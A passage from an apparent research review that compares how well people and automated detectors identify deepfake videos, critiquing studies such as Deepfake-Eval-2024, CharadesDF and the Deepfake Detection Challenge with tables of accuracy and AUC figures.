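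The detector may also have failed because of how the fakes were made. Groh and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on face swaps, while the leaders' fakes were lip-syncs. They don't say where the clips came from. The best-known fakes matching their description are two advertisements that the American campaign group RepresentUs released in September 2020, shortly before the experiment, in which Kim and Putin address Americans in English. If the researchers used these, the lip-sync explanation fails, because the advertisements were reportedly face swaps. Fortune (2020) reported that the producers hired actors with builds similar to the two leaders'. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in St. Cloud State University's *deepfake putin* (2020), they swapped the faces with open-source software and had a post-production crew clean up the flaws. The cleanup would have made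 the fakes harder to catch for a detector that relies on those flaws.

Viewers also relied heavily on the fake Putin's face. In half the trials, the researchers turned the clip upside down, covered the eyes or shifted the top half of the face out of line with the bottom half. On the competition clips, each change lowered recruited viewers' accuracy by four to six percentage points. On the fake Putin, misaligning the face lowered accuracy by 21 points and covering the eyes lowered it by 10. Neither change hides that Putin is speaking English, so both should have had little effect if the English had been the main giveaway.

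Finally, the detector classified two of only four clips correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 7% to 93%. Groh and colleagues call for a larger sample before anyone draws conclusions about political deepfakes. The clips do show that the detector can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar material, and that this can mislead people. After viewers saw its predictions, the share who correctly identified the fake Kim fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the fake Putin fell from 70% to 55%. On the competition clips, where the detector was usually right, seeing its predictions raised recruited viewers' accuracy from 66% to 73%.

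### The same speeches as text, sound and video

A fairer test of context would keep the speakers and the forgery method the same and vary what viewers see and hear. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. The experiments did not test detectors.

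Most of the material came from the Presidential Deepfakes Dataset, a set of 32 clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden that average 21 seconds. Half are genuine. For the other half, the researchers wrote a script, recorded a professional voice actor reading it and used lip-sync software to fit real footage of the president to the recording. For the later experiments, they made better fakes by using more suitable footage, touching up the picture and adding background noise. They also made a second version of each fake in which a speech model trained on the president's voice replaced the actor.

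In the first experiment, 501 people judged all 32 speeches, each in a randomly chosen format. They knew that half were fake and learned the answer after each one. In the third experiment, 1,006 people judged 20 speeches without being told how many were fake or whether their answers were right. That experiment used the improved fakes with synthetic voices.

| Format | Accuracy, original fakes | Accuracy, improved fakes with synthetic voices |
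|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People judging by the words alone were barely better than chance at telling real from fake, even though they knew who was supposed to have said them. Audio and video helped much more than the words did. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

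However, the transcript result is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers balanced speeches that fit the public's idea of each president's views with speeches that don't, and checked this with a separate survey. If the balance holds among both fakes and genuine clips, as the design implies, viewers can learn almost nothing by asking "would Trump say that?", so the cue has no validity in Brunswik's sense in this dataset. The researchers also avoided sensational scripts in case the fakes spread beyond the study. Many deepfakes in circulation contain startling announcements that a reader might doubt or look up, so the words may help people spot fakes more outside the experiment than they did in it.

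The advantage of sound and video comes partly from familiarity with the speaker, not only from spotting technical flaws. Most Americans know Trump's and Biden's voices, and recognising an impostor's voice requires that knowledge. People lack this context when they watch a clip of a stranger, and so does a detector that has no recording of the real voice to compare.

Synthetic voices weaken that advantage. In the second experiment, 302 people watched videos with both kinds of fake voice. They identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice, which came from a 2023 speech model. They correctly accepted 86% of the genuine clips of the presidents. The researchers used both voices for the same speeches, so this comparison is much cleaner than the one between strangers and leaders. The effect varied by speech and was statistically significant for five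 of the 16 when the researchers tested each separately.

The third experiment also varied the share of speeches that were fake, which was 20% for some people and 80% for others. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but those who saw mostly fakes were 7 percentage points more accurate on genuine speeches and 6 points less accurate on fakes, so they were less inclined to call any given speech fake. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect fakes to be so common. Even 20% is far above any plausible share in ordinary news, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when fakes are rare.

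### Viewers who were not looking for fakes

In all of these experiments, the participants knew they were looking for fakes, whereas someone scrolling through social media usually isn't looking for them. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 Americans that they would be judging people's communication styles. Each person watched two ten-second clips from the early sample of the Deepfake Detection Challenge and rated things like the speaker's tone and likability. The researchers waited until after these ratings to explain what deepfakes are and ask whether the people in the clips had been real.

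Participants were right 51% of the time. They mistook 1,429 fakes for genuine clips, about 72% of the fakes they saw. They labeled about 28% of the fakes and roughly a quarter of the genuine clips as fake, so their answers barely distinguished between the two.

Lovato and colleagues compare the 51% with the 66% in the PNAS study and suggest that the lack of a warning may explain the difference. It probably explains some of the difference, but viewers were not randomly assigned to be warned or not, and the two studies used different clips and participants. Viewers in the Lovato study also had to answer from memory, after seeing both clips and filling in a questionnaire. The question itself was odd, because it asked whether the main person was real or "fictionally created for this video", while a face swap shows a real person with another real person's face.

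The fifth experiment by Groh and colleagues offers better evidence. They showed 200 people some of the improved fakes and genuine speeches as text, sound or video, and asked only what came to mind. Three researchers then read the answers and marked those that expressed suspicion.

| Format | Fakes that aroused suspicion | Genuine speeches that aroused suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7% | 5% |
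| Sound only | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 32% | 6% |

In the second experiment, people who were asked directly had identified 72% of fake videos of this type. When people weren't asked, only 32% of viewings of fake videos prompted any doubt. The true gap may be smaller, because some people may have had doubts and not written them down. Only 6% of viewings of real videos prompted doubt, so unprompted viewers could tell real from fake to some extent, unlike Lovato and colleagues' viewers. Familiar speakers, longer clips and the chance to respond straight away may have helped.

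The fifth experiment also tested a mild warning by showing the man with the changing face first to a random half of the participants and last to the rest. Seeing him first raised suspicion of the fakes by about 7 points and of the genuine speeches by about 6, but only the increase for the genuine speeches was statistically significant. The reminder that deepfakes exist seems to have made people more suspicious in general without making them much better at telling which videos were fake.

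### What people use when they know the speaker

Chen and Goh asked 195 participants, most of them in their twenties, to each judge two fake and two genuine clips from a pool of 20 YouTube videos of public figures. After each verdict, participants ticked on a list the clues that had influenced them. They correctly identified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the genuine clips, and were equally confident about both.

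The paper concludes that some clues help more than others, based on a table meant to show how accurate people were when they used each clue. But the figures evidently show how often people used each clue, not how well it worked. People made 390 judgements of fakes and 390 of genuine clips, and every figure in the accuracy columns equals the number of judgements in which they ticked that clue divided by 390. For example, people ticked appearance in 327 of the 390 judgements of fakes, which gives 0.84, the same as its listed "accuracy" on fakes.

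| Clue | Share of judgements of fakes | Share of judgements of genuine clips |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the face or person | 84% | 78% |
| Voice | 69% | 81% |
| Intuition | 70% | 59% |
| Prior knowledge of the person or event | 61% | 62% |
| Surroundings | 58% | 55% |
| Wording and language | 47% | 55% |
| Outside sources, such as fact checks | 47% | 40% |

Viewers used prior knowledge in about three judgements in five, and appearance and voice more often. They ticked at least one clue each from sight, sound and knowledge in 80% of judgements of fakes and 75% of judgements of genuine clips. Chen and Goh acknowledge that the ready-made list may have prompted viewers to tick clues they would not have thought of themselves.

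It is harder to say whether knowledge made people more accurate. Viewers who used sight and knowledge but not sound were right on 37 of 39 fakes but only 9 of 18 genuine clips, which looks more like a readiness to say "fake" than skill. People may also have decided that a clip was fake before ticking the clues that justified it, the reverse of the order the analysis assumes. For fakes, the number of kinds of evidence people used made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

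People who spot a fake can also be wrong about what was altered. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, asked paid online workers whether clips were fake and whether the sound, the picture or both had been altered. In clips from one of their two datasets, the Trusted Media Challenge, workers who correctly flagged a clip with altered sound as fake blamed the picture alone in 72% of cases.

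That study also shows how much human accuracy depends on the test set. With the same instructions and payment, workers missed fakes in 37% of judgements on the Trusted Media Challenge and 55% on another collection, AV-Deepfake1M. The false alarm rate was 22.5% on both. The Trusted Media clips were longer, with a median of 56 seconds against 7, which gave viewers more to examine, though the fakes also differed in other ways. Combining workers' judgements didn't solve the problem, although averaging had largely done so for the competition clips. When Soprano and colleagues took a majority vote of ten workers, it missed 44% of the Trusted Media fakes and 72% of those in AV-Deepfake1M, because on many fakes most workers made the same mistake.

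### When context misleads

Knowing the speaker helps only when a fake departs from what the viewer expects. Of the 60 videos in the second experiment by Groh and colleagues, the hardest fake to identify showed Trump, in a synthetic voice, professing phenomenal respect for women. The hardest genuine video showed Barack Obama talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev near a microphone that neither knew was on. The first was probably hard because it sounded like something Trump would say in public, and the second because it sounded unlike a normal presidential appearance. The easiest fakes, which 97% of viewers identified, were two in which Trump announces that AIDS has been eradicated and that deepfakes could make him say ridiculous things. Viewers could reject both on content alone. These are single videos, which may also differ in technical quality.

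Real footage can also make a fake soundtrack more believable. In their fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues replaced the sound of real speeches with a voice actor reading the same words, and asked 206 people whether they were hearing the president or an actor. People recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% when they could also see the footage. On the genuine recordings, adding the picture raised accuracy from 76% to 84%. Seeing the president made people more likely to believe the voice was his, whether or not it was.

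The Putin advertisement shows how this can happen in circulation. EBU Spotlight's *The Putin 'democracy' video*, a fact check by the European Broadcasting Union, reported that an Instagram user shared the advertisement in 2023 with the caption "truth", in a split screen with a man reacting to it. In the clip, Putin tells Americans that he has no need to interfere with their democracy because they are damaging it themselves. Viewers who already believed that may have found the message too apt to question, and the caption and the man's approving reaction would have reinforced it.

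The fact-checkers started from the same context and reached the opposite conclusion. Putin rarely speaks English in public, so they found a 2013 recording in which he does and noticed that the voice was different from the one in the clip. They then searched for the words of the speech, which led them to the original campaign. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, reasoned that an address by Putin to the American people in English would have made news worldwide, and found no reports of one.

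## Tidy clips and home recordings: two comparisons from 2026

Two studies published in early 2026 compared people with detectors on clips of strangers, so viewers couldn't draw on knowledge of the speaker. Both concluded that people spot fake video better than detectors do. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used unusually tidy clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) used a standard benchmark and a new set of home recordings. The first result depends heavily on the choice of detectors. The second is much stronger for the home recordings than for the benchmark.

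### From 658 clips to 70

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues drew 336 genuine and 322 fake clips at random from the challenge and kept 35 of each. Each clip had to be in landscape format, with good light and sound and no text on screen. It had to show one person, who appeared in no other clip, talking towards the camera without walking around. They also checked lip movements to exclude clips with replaced sound, and trimmed each clip to ten seconds.

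These rules make sense for an experiment on how people judge faces, because they remove other reasons for getting a clip wrong. But the challenge's clips were already plain, and the filter removed most of the variety they had. It excluded dark clips, vertical phone video, test clips with text added by the challenge's organisers, and the two-person scenes on which the winning detector had apparently done poorly in the study by Groh and colleagues. Only 11% of the clips passed, although the ban on repeating a person may account for many of the exclusions.

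The viewers were 1,901 students, about half of whom watched without sound. They rated each face on a scale from fake to real. In a companion study, another 2,203 students rated still images of faces.

| | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, video | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Better of two detectors, video | 83% | 14% | 49% |
| Students, images | 31% | 67% | 49% |
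| Better of two detectors, images | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The video detector correctly identified 29 of the 35 fakes and 5 of the 35 genuine clips. It flagged 59 of the 70 clips as fake, and flagged genuine clips slightly more often than fakes. The second video detector was right on 39% of the clips, which is still compatible with guessing on a test this small.

### Detectors from 2018 and 2019

The better video detector was XceptionNet, in the version Rössler and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ in 2019. The other, a 2018 design, analyses a sequence of whole frames. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest it did worse because these fakes altered only the face, so most of what it analysed was unaltered background.

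They picked detectors that had never trained on the challenge's clips and left out newer ones that had, such as GenConViT, because those might already have been trained on the test clips. They acknowledge that this may have kept the software from performing as well as it could. They could have avoided the overlap without excluding these detectors by using the challenge's separate test sets, which show people who appear in none of its training clips.

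The choice of detector probably decided the outcome. The students did about as well as the recruited viewers in the study by Groh and colleagues, who were right on 66% of the challenge's clips and accepted 75% of the genuine ones. The competition's winning detector scored 80% in that study. The material was similar in both studies, and people did worse than a detector trained on the same collection but better than XceptionNet, which was trained on another and was already seven years old when the student study came out.

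The filter left no clips with bad lighting, captions, walking or extra faces, so these can't explain XceptionNet's failure. The detector failed on frontal, well-lit faces like those it had learned from, presumably because the fakes or the footage differed from its training data in less visible ways.

The detector's threshold may also have been wrong for this material. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.67 for the students, but only accuracy at a fixed threshold for the detectors. Postiglione and colleagues trained the same design on FaceForensics++ and report both accuracy and AUC. On their home recordings, it was right 58% of the time but had an AUC of 0.68, so its scores contained more information than its verdicts. The same may or may not be true of the 70 challenge clips.

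### The image study and the headlines

The 97% for images comes from much more favourable conditions. The genuine faces were photographs from Flickr, and the fakes all came from one generator, StyleGAN2, which invents faces of people who don't exist. The researchers discarded any fakes with visible warping, which removed the flaws a person would notice first but probably not the faint statistical patterns a detector can use. They also chose two image detectors that earlier work had found effective on this family of generators. The better one reached 97% and the other 79%, while the students' average AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

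Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that software is better than people at detecting fake still images but worse at detecting fake videos. Movement may well help people, but the two studies also differ in other ways. The image study used invented faces and detectors matched to the generator, while the video study used face swaps and detectors that were not matched to anything in the test. The competition winner's score suggests that a detector trained on similar face swaps might have reversed the video result.

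Press coverage left most of this out. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* called the video result a "surprising twist" but didn't mention how old the detectors were or how the clips were selected. The University of Florida's press release, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), cautioned that controlled conditions may not reflect real online content. It also attributed people's success to subtle inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't record which clues the students used.

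In the same release, co-author Brian Cahill, a psychologist, said that videos have more cues and offer "a richer context". He evidently meant that a moving face gives viewers more to go on than a photograph. But these videos had almost no context about who was speaking, what they were claiming or where the clip came from, and the filter had removed some of what there was.

The release also reported that students in a better mood did worse at detecting fake videos, but the effect was tiny. Mood, analytical thinking, internet skills and the other measures, together with age, gender and whether the sound was on, accounted for about 10% of the differences in how well students did.

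The human result predates 2026 too. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented it in May 2024, in a conference poster also titled *Is This Real?*.

### A judge chopping wood

The second study began in early 2025, when an American judge asked Postiglione and colleagues to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. He sent them a real video, and they replaced his face with those of two consenting people. Detectors failed to identify the results as fake, and human observers also had difficulty doing so.

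The researchers suspected the footage because the judge had been filmed outdoors with a moving, zooming camera, and his face was often small and was partly hidden whenever he brought the axe down. Ordinary phone video is often like this but benchmark video rarely is, so they decided to compare people and detectors on both kinds of video.

The benchmark was DF40, which Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024) built because they thought the field was training detectors on outdated fakes. Many detectors look for the blended edges that older face-swapping programs leave around a face. Some newer programs generate the whole frame, including the background, so they leave no such edges. DF40 covers 40 deepfake methods, including 10 for face swaps and 13 for reenactment, with over 100,000 fake videos and a million fake images.

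Yan and colleagues took most of DF40's genuine footage from FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF to check earlier findings against the new fakes. DF40 updates the forgery methods but keeps the scenes of 2019, mostly frontal faces from YouTube. Postiglione and colleagues sampled 500 genuine videos and 500 fakes made with ten of DF40's methods.

Their own collection, CharadesDF, does roughly the opposite. They paid 100 Americans to record five videos each at home, lasting 15 to 30 seconds and following short scripts such as drinking from a mug, opening a closet or talking while moving around a room. The scripts came from Charades, an older collection of everyday activities filmed in people's homes. Each participant also supplied a clear photograph to use as a source face. The researchers then made 500 face swaps with FaceFusion, a free program that requires no coding. They used five of its swapping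 models, ranging from the default to an older one of lower quality, on 100 videos each.

The resulting videos are darker and blurrier than those in DF40. Software found a face in 81% of the frames on average, compared with nearly all frames in DF40, and faces in profile or partly covered were much more common.

### What the averages hide

For each collection, 100 people rated 60 clips on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic". The researchers also trained 32 detector designs on each of three collections. One design couldn't learn from Celeb-DF, which left 95 working variants.

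| Accuracy | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average of all 95 detector variants | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Average, trained on FaceForensics++ | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| Average, trained on Celeb-DF | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Average, trained on DF40 | 71.3% | 53.2% |
| Best single variant | 93.4% | 63.1% |

Postiglione and colleagues conclude that people outperform detectors on both collections, but on DF40 this is true only of the averages. Sixteen of the 95 variants beat the average person, including 15 of the 32 that had trained on other DF40 clips, and the best was right on 93% of clips. Someone choosing a detector would pick one of the better ones. The detectors' average also includes some variants that evidently didn't work. On CharadesDF, 11 of the 95 gave essentially every clip the same verdict, seven of them "fake" and four "genuine".

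The result for CharadesDF is far more convincing, because no detector variant performed nearly as well as the average person. The detector that scored 93.4% on DF40 scored 52.0% on CharadesDF's home recordings. Training on newer and more varied fakes raised average accuracy considerably on DF40 but made no difference on CharadesDF.

Unfamiliar face-swapping software is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two of the five FaceFusion models were versions of InSwapper, which is also one of DF40's methods. The variants trained on DF40 had therefore probably learned from closely related fakes, but not from this kind of footage. However, the published accuracies combine all five models, so they don't show whether the detectors did any better on the two InSwapper versions.

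As with XceptionNet, the detectors' scores separated real from fake better than their verdicts did. Effort, a detector trained on FaceForensics++, had the highest AUC on CharadesDF at 0.753, but its accuracy was only 57.7%. The average person had a higher AUC, 0.846.

The detectors may perform worse on such footage than these figures show. The researchers' face-finding software found no face in 221 of the 1,000 CharadesDF clips, which left 779. They write that they tested every detector on all 1,000, but the scores fit the smaller number. A detector that calls everything fake should score exactly 50% on a balanced set, and several such detectors scored 49.3%, which matches 384 fakes out of 779. If only those 779 clips were scored, the results leave out more than a fifth of the set, probably including many of the clips with the least visible faces.

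CharadesDF is more realistic than DF40 in what the camera records, but not in the other two kinds of context. Viewers still don't know the speakers, and a clip of a man opening a closet contains no claim they could check. The clips also have no added captions or music and hadn't passed through several platforms. People therefore beat the detectors here without relying on knowledge of the speaker or the event. CharadesDF can't be used to test whether they would do even better with that knowledge.

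### Face size, lighting and pose

To find out what made clips difficult, Postiglione and colleagues measured 20 features of each video and used regression to estimate each feature's effect on accuracy while holding the others constant.

Face size was the most consistent predictor of accuracy. On DF40, people's accuracy rose from about 67% on the smallest faces to 87% on the largest, and the detectors' rose from 61% to 69%. On CharadesDF, the relationship was weaker and statistically significant only for the detectors. But face size can't explain why detectors did so much worse on the home recordings, because faces filled about the same share of the picture in both collections, just under 8% on average.

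The detectors were less accurate on both collections when the eyes were farther apart in pixels. This is compatible with the opposite finding on face size, because when a face's share of the frame is held constant, a greater distance in pixels mainly means a higher-resolution video. The researchers scaled every face to 256 by 256 pixels before analysis, and they suspect that this misled the detectors. Visual noise also lowered the detectors' accuracy on both collections, but it affected people less.

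Lighting and pose mattered less than the story of the judge's video would suggest. Extreme lighting had no significant effect. On CharadesDF, detectors did slightly worse with brighter faces, the reverse of what one might expect. Profile views and covered faces made no significant difference to people or detectors, and a slight turn of the head mattered only when the researchers combined the results for both.

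These results don't rule out an effect of messy scenes. DF40 has hardly any profile views or covered faces, and on CharadesDF the detectors performed so close to chance that there was little variation to explain. The analysis also left out clips in which no face could be found, and its 20 features didn't include camera movement, one of the originally suspected causes. Together the features accounted for at most 14% of the variation in accuracy between clips, so most of what makes a clip hard remains unidentified. Experiments that change only compression or only size are better suited to finding causes.

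### Combining people and software

Postiglione and colleagues also tested whether groups did better than individuals. They converted every answer to a score between 0 (genuine) and 1 (fake) and took a weighted average:

$$p_v = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,v}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *p* with the subscripts *j* and *v* is the score that person or detector *j* gave to clip *v*, and the weight *w* is *j*'s accuracy on other clips. They calculated this separately for people and detectors, then averaged the two results so that 95 detectors wouldn't outweigh about six viewers per clip. They also counted confident errors, meaning scores more than 0.7 away from the truth.

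| | Accuracy, DF40 | Accuracy, CharadesDF | Confident errors, DF40 | Confident errors, CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 74.3% | 78.4% | 19.0% | 17.1% |
| Individual detectors | 61.0% | 53.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from combining human judgments. This worked much better than the majority votes that Soprano and colleagues took, presumably because viewers here made different mistakes. Adding detectors raised accuracy by another five points on DF40, though the best single detector was almost as accurate by itself. On CharadesDF, adding detectors didn't improve accuracy.

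Using a simple average instead of a weighted one lowers the detectors' combined accuracy on DF40 from 87% to 80%, but hardly changes the figure for people. Setting the weights requires labelled clips of the same kind, which a newsroom examining an unfamiliar video is unlikely to have.

Postiglione and colleagues emphasize that combining people and detectors eliminated confident errors. Part of this effect comes from averaging the scores. Suppose viewers give a fake a combined score of 0.2, a confident error, and the detectors give it 0.5. The average is 0.35, which no longer counts as a confident error but still classifies the fake as genuine. The combined system still misclassified about 8% of CharadesDF clips. A less confident error is still useful if it prompts someone to check the clip again.

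The researchers also stress that people and detectors never made confident errors on the same clip, but such errors were so rare after averaging that any overlap would have been surprising. On CharadesDF, the people's average was confidently wrong on eight of the 779 clips, and the detectors' average on seven. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 8 × 7 / 779, or about 0.07 clips. On DF40 it would be 0.02. The results are compatible with independent errors, which is enough for averaging to help, but they don't show that people tend to be right when detectors are wrong, or the reverse.

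People and detectors did tend to make opposite errors. All eight of the people's confident errors on CharadesDF were fakes they took for genuine, as were 14 of 19 on DF40. All eight of the detectors' confident errors across the two collections were genuine videos they flagged as fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found the same pattern: students took half the fakes for genuine, while XceptionNet flagged 86% of the genuine clips as fake. Chen and Goh also found that people were more accurate on genuine videos.

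People's tendency to accept videos as real is thus fairly well supported, but detectors' tendency to flag them as fake is less general than it looks. Four of the 95 variants flagged almost nothing on CharadesDF, and the winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge classified the fakes of Kim and Putin as real with high confidence. Anyone planning to have people correct a detector's mistakes therefore needs to check which mistakes that detector makes.

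People's confidence may be more useful than a detector's for deciding which clips need a second look. On CharadesDF, viewers' confidence averaged 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is complete uncertainty. For detectors, the averages were 0.82 and 0.80. But viewers' confidence in their abilities before the test was unrelated to how well they did.

### Which detectors and which viewers

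Neither study included a commercial detector. Postiglione and colleagues tested a wide range of detectors designed for research, but trained them on collections from 2019 and 2024, and they acknowledge that newer designs or training methods might narrow the gap. Their findings are good evidence that detectors trained on the field's usual collections don't work on home video, but much weaker evidence about commercial detectors that may have been trained on phone footage.

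People would probably score lower in everyday viewing than they did in either study, because participants knew they were looking for fakes and half of what they saw was fake. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested four ways browsing differs from such experiments. They made fakes rare, showed clips briefly, lowered the video quality or gave viewers something else to do at the same time. Each change made people worse at detecting fakes.

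Better fakes could also lower the scores. The students judged face swaps from 2019 and 2020, and the fakes in CharadesDF all came from a free program at its standard settings, with no wholly generated video. Rikard-Bell (2026) reported in *Think you can spot a deepfake?* that researchers at Utah Valley University fooled most of their test subjects with public tools and a student's old laptop. Professional experience may offer little protection. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, said in July that deepfakes now evade some of those tools and that he no longer trusts his own eyes.

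## Deepfake-Eval-2024: clips that users reported as suspicious

Researchers who want realistic test clips can collect deepfakes that people have already posted instead of filming scenes themselves. Such clips have the famous faces, editing and repeated compression that the home recordings in CharadesDF lacked. But the way researchers search for them determines which deepfakes end up in the test. The largest early collection came from searching for videos labelled as deepfakes. Deepfake-Eval-2024 relies mainly on clips that people found suspicious and reported to find out whether they were real.

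### Searching for the word "deepfake"

Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 face-swap videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in February 2020 for *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*. They searched for terms such as "deepfake" and "faceswap", followed links from two Reddit forums, and dropped any video whose title and description contained none of their search terms. They then checked whether the videos were fake by looking for visible flaws, and relied on the title and description when a fake was too good to judge by eye. They left out pornography.

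The videos differed from research material in several ways. About 26% showed more than one face, while at least 92% of the clips in each of six research collections showed only one. Nearly a third ran for more than 100 seconds, and some contained long stretches of unaltered footage. Of the YouTube descriptions that named the software, 94% named DeepFaceLab, a free program that none of the six research collections had used.

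Pu and colleagues ran seven published detectors on these videos and an equal number of genuine ones. They scored them by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged clips that are fake) with recall *R* (the share of fakes that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When half the clips are fake, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%, so a useful detector has to score higher than that. The researchers picked the setting that gave each detector its best score on each collection, so the figures are upper limits. They later added Selim Seferbekov's winning entry from the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

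| F1 score | Online deepfakes | Six research collections, pooled | FaceForensics++ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsuleForensics | 77% | 66% | 95% |
| DSP-FWA | 76% | 72% | 93% |
| MesoNet | 74% | 55% | 67% |
| FWA | 73% | 67% | 81% |
| Multi-Task | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| VA | 67% | 61% | 58% |
| XceptionNet | 66% | 60% | 100% |
| Seferbekov's detector | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Three of the seven detectors did no better on the online deepfakes than if they had flagged every video. Pu and colleagues reasonably concluded that existing detectors weren't ready for use. But six of the seven did worse on the pooled research clips than on the online videos, so the table doesn't show that online deepfakes are harder in general. XceptionNet scored 100% on FaceForensics++, which it had trained on, and only 38% on Celeb-DF, well below its score on the online videos. Most of these detectors did poorly on unfamiliar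 material, whether it came from research datasets or from online. Seferbekov's detector was the exception, scoring 91% on both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, neither of which it had trained on, and 81% on the online videos, where it flagged about 38% of the genuine clips.

Retraining CapsuleForensics with 50 of the online fakes raised its score on them from 77% to 91%, while retraining it on more clips from the research collections lowered the score to 71%. This is good evidence that a few relevant clips can help a detector more than many unrepresentative ones, although the gain is probably inflated. Sixteen channels had posted three-quarters of the YouTube videos, so a random sample of 50 fakes would have included work by many of the creators whose other videos were used to test the detector. Retraining MesoNet, a much smaller network, in the same way made it worse.

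### Labelled fakes and suspected fakes

People who title a video "deepfake" aren't trying to fool anyone. All the Bilibili videos came from Zao, an app that puts the user's face into film scenes, and much of the YouTube material came from a few prolific hobbyists. Searching for the label can't find a forged speech that its maker posted as real, which is the kind of deepfake a newsroom most needs to catch. Pu and colleagues warn against treating their collection as representative of all deepfakes online.

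Searching for videos labelled as deepfakes also yields no genuine clips, so researchers have to get those from somewhere else. User reports include both fake and genuine clips, because people report real footage that looks odd or seems too convenient. A detector tested on reported clips therefore has to recognize genuine footage that people doubted, which is much closer to a fact-checker's work than separating face swaps from unrelated videos.

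User reports miss fakes that nobody suspects. They also over-represent the concerns of people who know about the reporting service. Collections built from recorded political incidents similarly depend on what journalists and researchers noticed.

### How TrueMedia built the set

TrueMedia.org was a non-profit that ran a free website for checking suspicious media. Journalists and fact-checkers were its main users from April 2024, and it opened to the general public in September. People could upload a file, paste a link or tag the organisation's bot on X. TrueMedia's staff also added posts flagged as possibly manipulated by Community Notes, X's system for users to correct other people's posts. TrueMedia's researchers built the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark from this material, which came from 88 websites. X was the largest source, followed by direct uploads, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

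| | Genuine | Fake | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1,072 | 964 | 45.1 hours |
| Audio | 1,110 | 710 | 56.5 hours |
| Images | 767 | 1,208 | – |

The audio includes soundtracks from the videos. Together, the audio and video cover 52 languages, though 79% of the material is in English. The paper's main text swaps the two image counts, but its supplement lists them correctly. Unlike the internet clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which outsiders can't inspect, these clips are available to anyone who shows that they work on deepfake detection. The researchers plan to drop this requirement in May 2027.

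Deepfake-Eval-2024 first removed duplicates, including different crops of the same video. It also removed everything without a photorealistic face, because most detectors look for altered faces. This excluded cartoons and paintings, but also invented scenes with no people, such as a fabricated explosion.

Three experienced annotators and four research interns then labelled the material. They looked for the original source using reverse image searches or searches for quotations, consulted fact checks, and examined the clip for signs of AI. If AI had made or changed any part of a clip, they labelled the whole clip fake. They counted real footage with a misleading caption as genuine, along with dubbed videos whose picture was unaltered.

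When no source established whether a video was genuine, the team often judged it by the mouth. Their written rules treated crisp lips that matched the sound perfectly as a sign of a genuine video, and lips that were roughly in time but looked unnatural as a sign of a fake. They labeled a video "unknown" if the picture was too poor to tell, or if it was a face swap from before 2023, because its makers might not have used AI. They discarded everything with that label.

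The head of the team rechecked about a tenth of the items that other people had labelled. The two labels differed for 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. Most of these disagreements were about whether an item was clear enough to label. One person chose "real" and the other "fake" for 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images.

### The fall of 50%, or 41%

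The researchers tested three open-source video detectors as released. GenConViT combines two common kinds of neural network, FTCN looks for irregularities from one frame to the next, and Styleflow tracks changes in a numerical description of the face. The researchers compared each detector's AUC on the new clips with its AUC on the datasets its makers had originally tested it on.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* reports in its abstract that AUC for video falls by 50% on average. Later papers repeat this figure, but it doesn't match the scores in the original paper. For example, GenConViT's AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.63, a relative drop of (0.96 − 0.63) / 0.96, or 34%.

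| Detector | AUC on earlier collections | AUC on the new clips | Relative fall | Fall measured from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 34% | 72% |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 43% | 100% |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 46% | 98% |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% | 90% |

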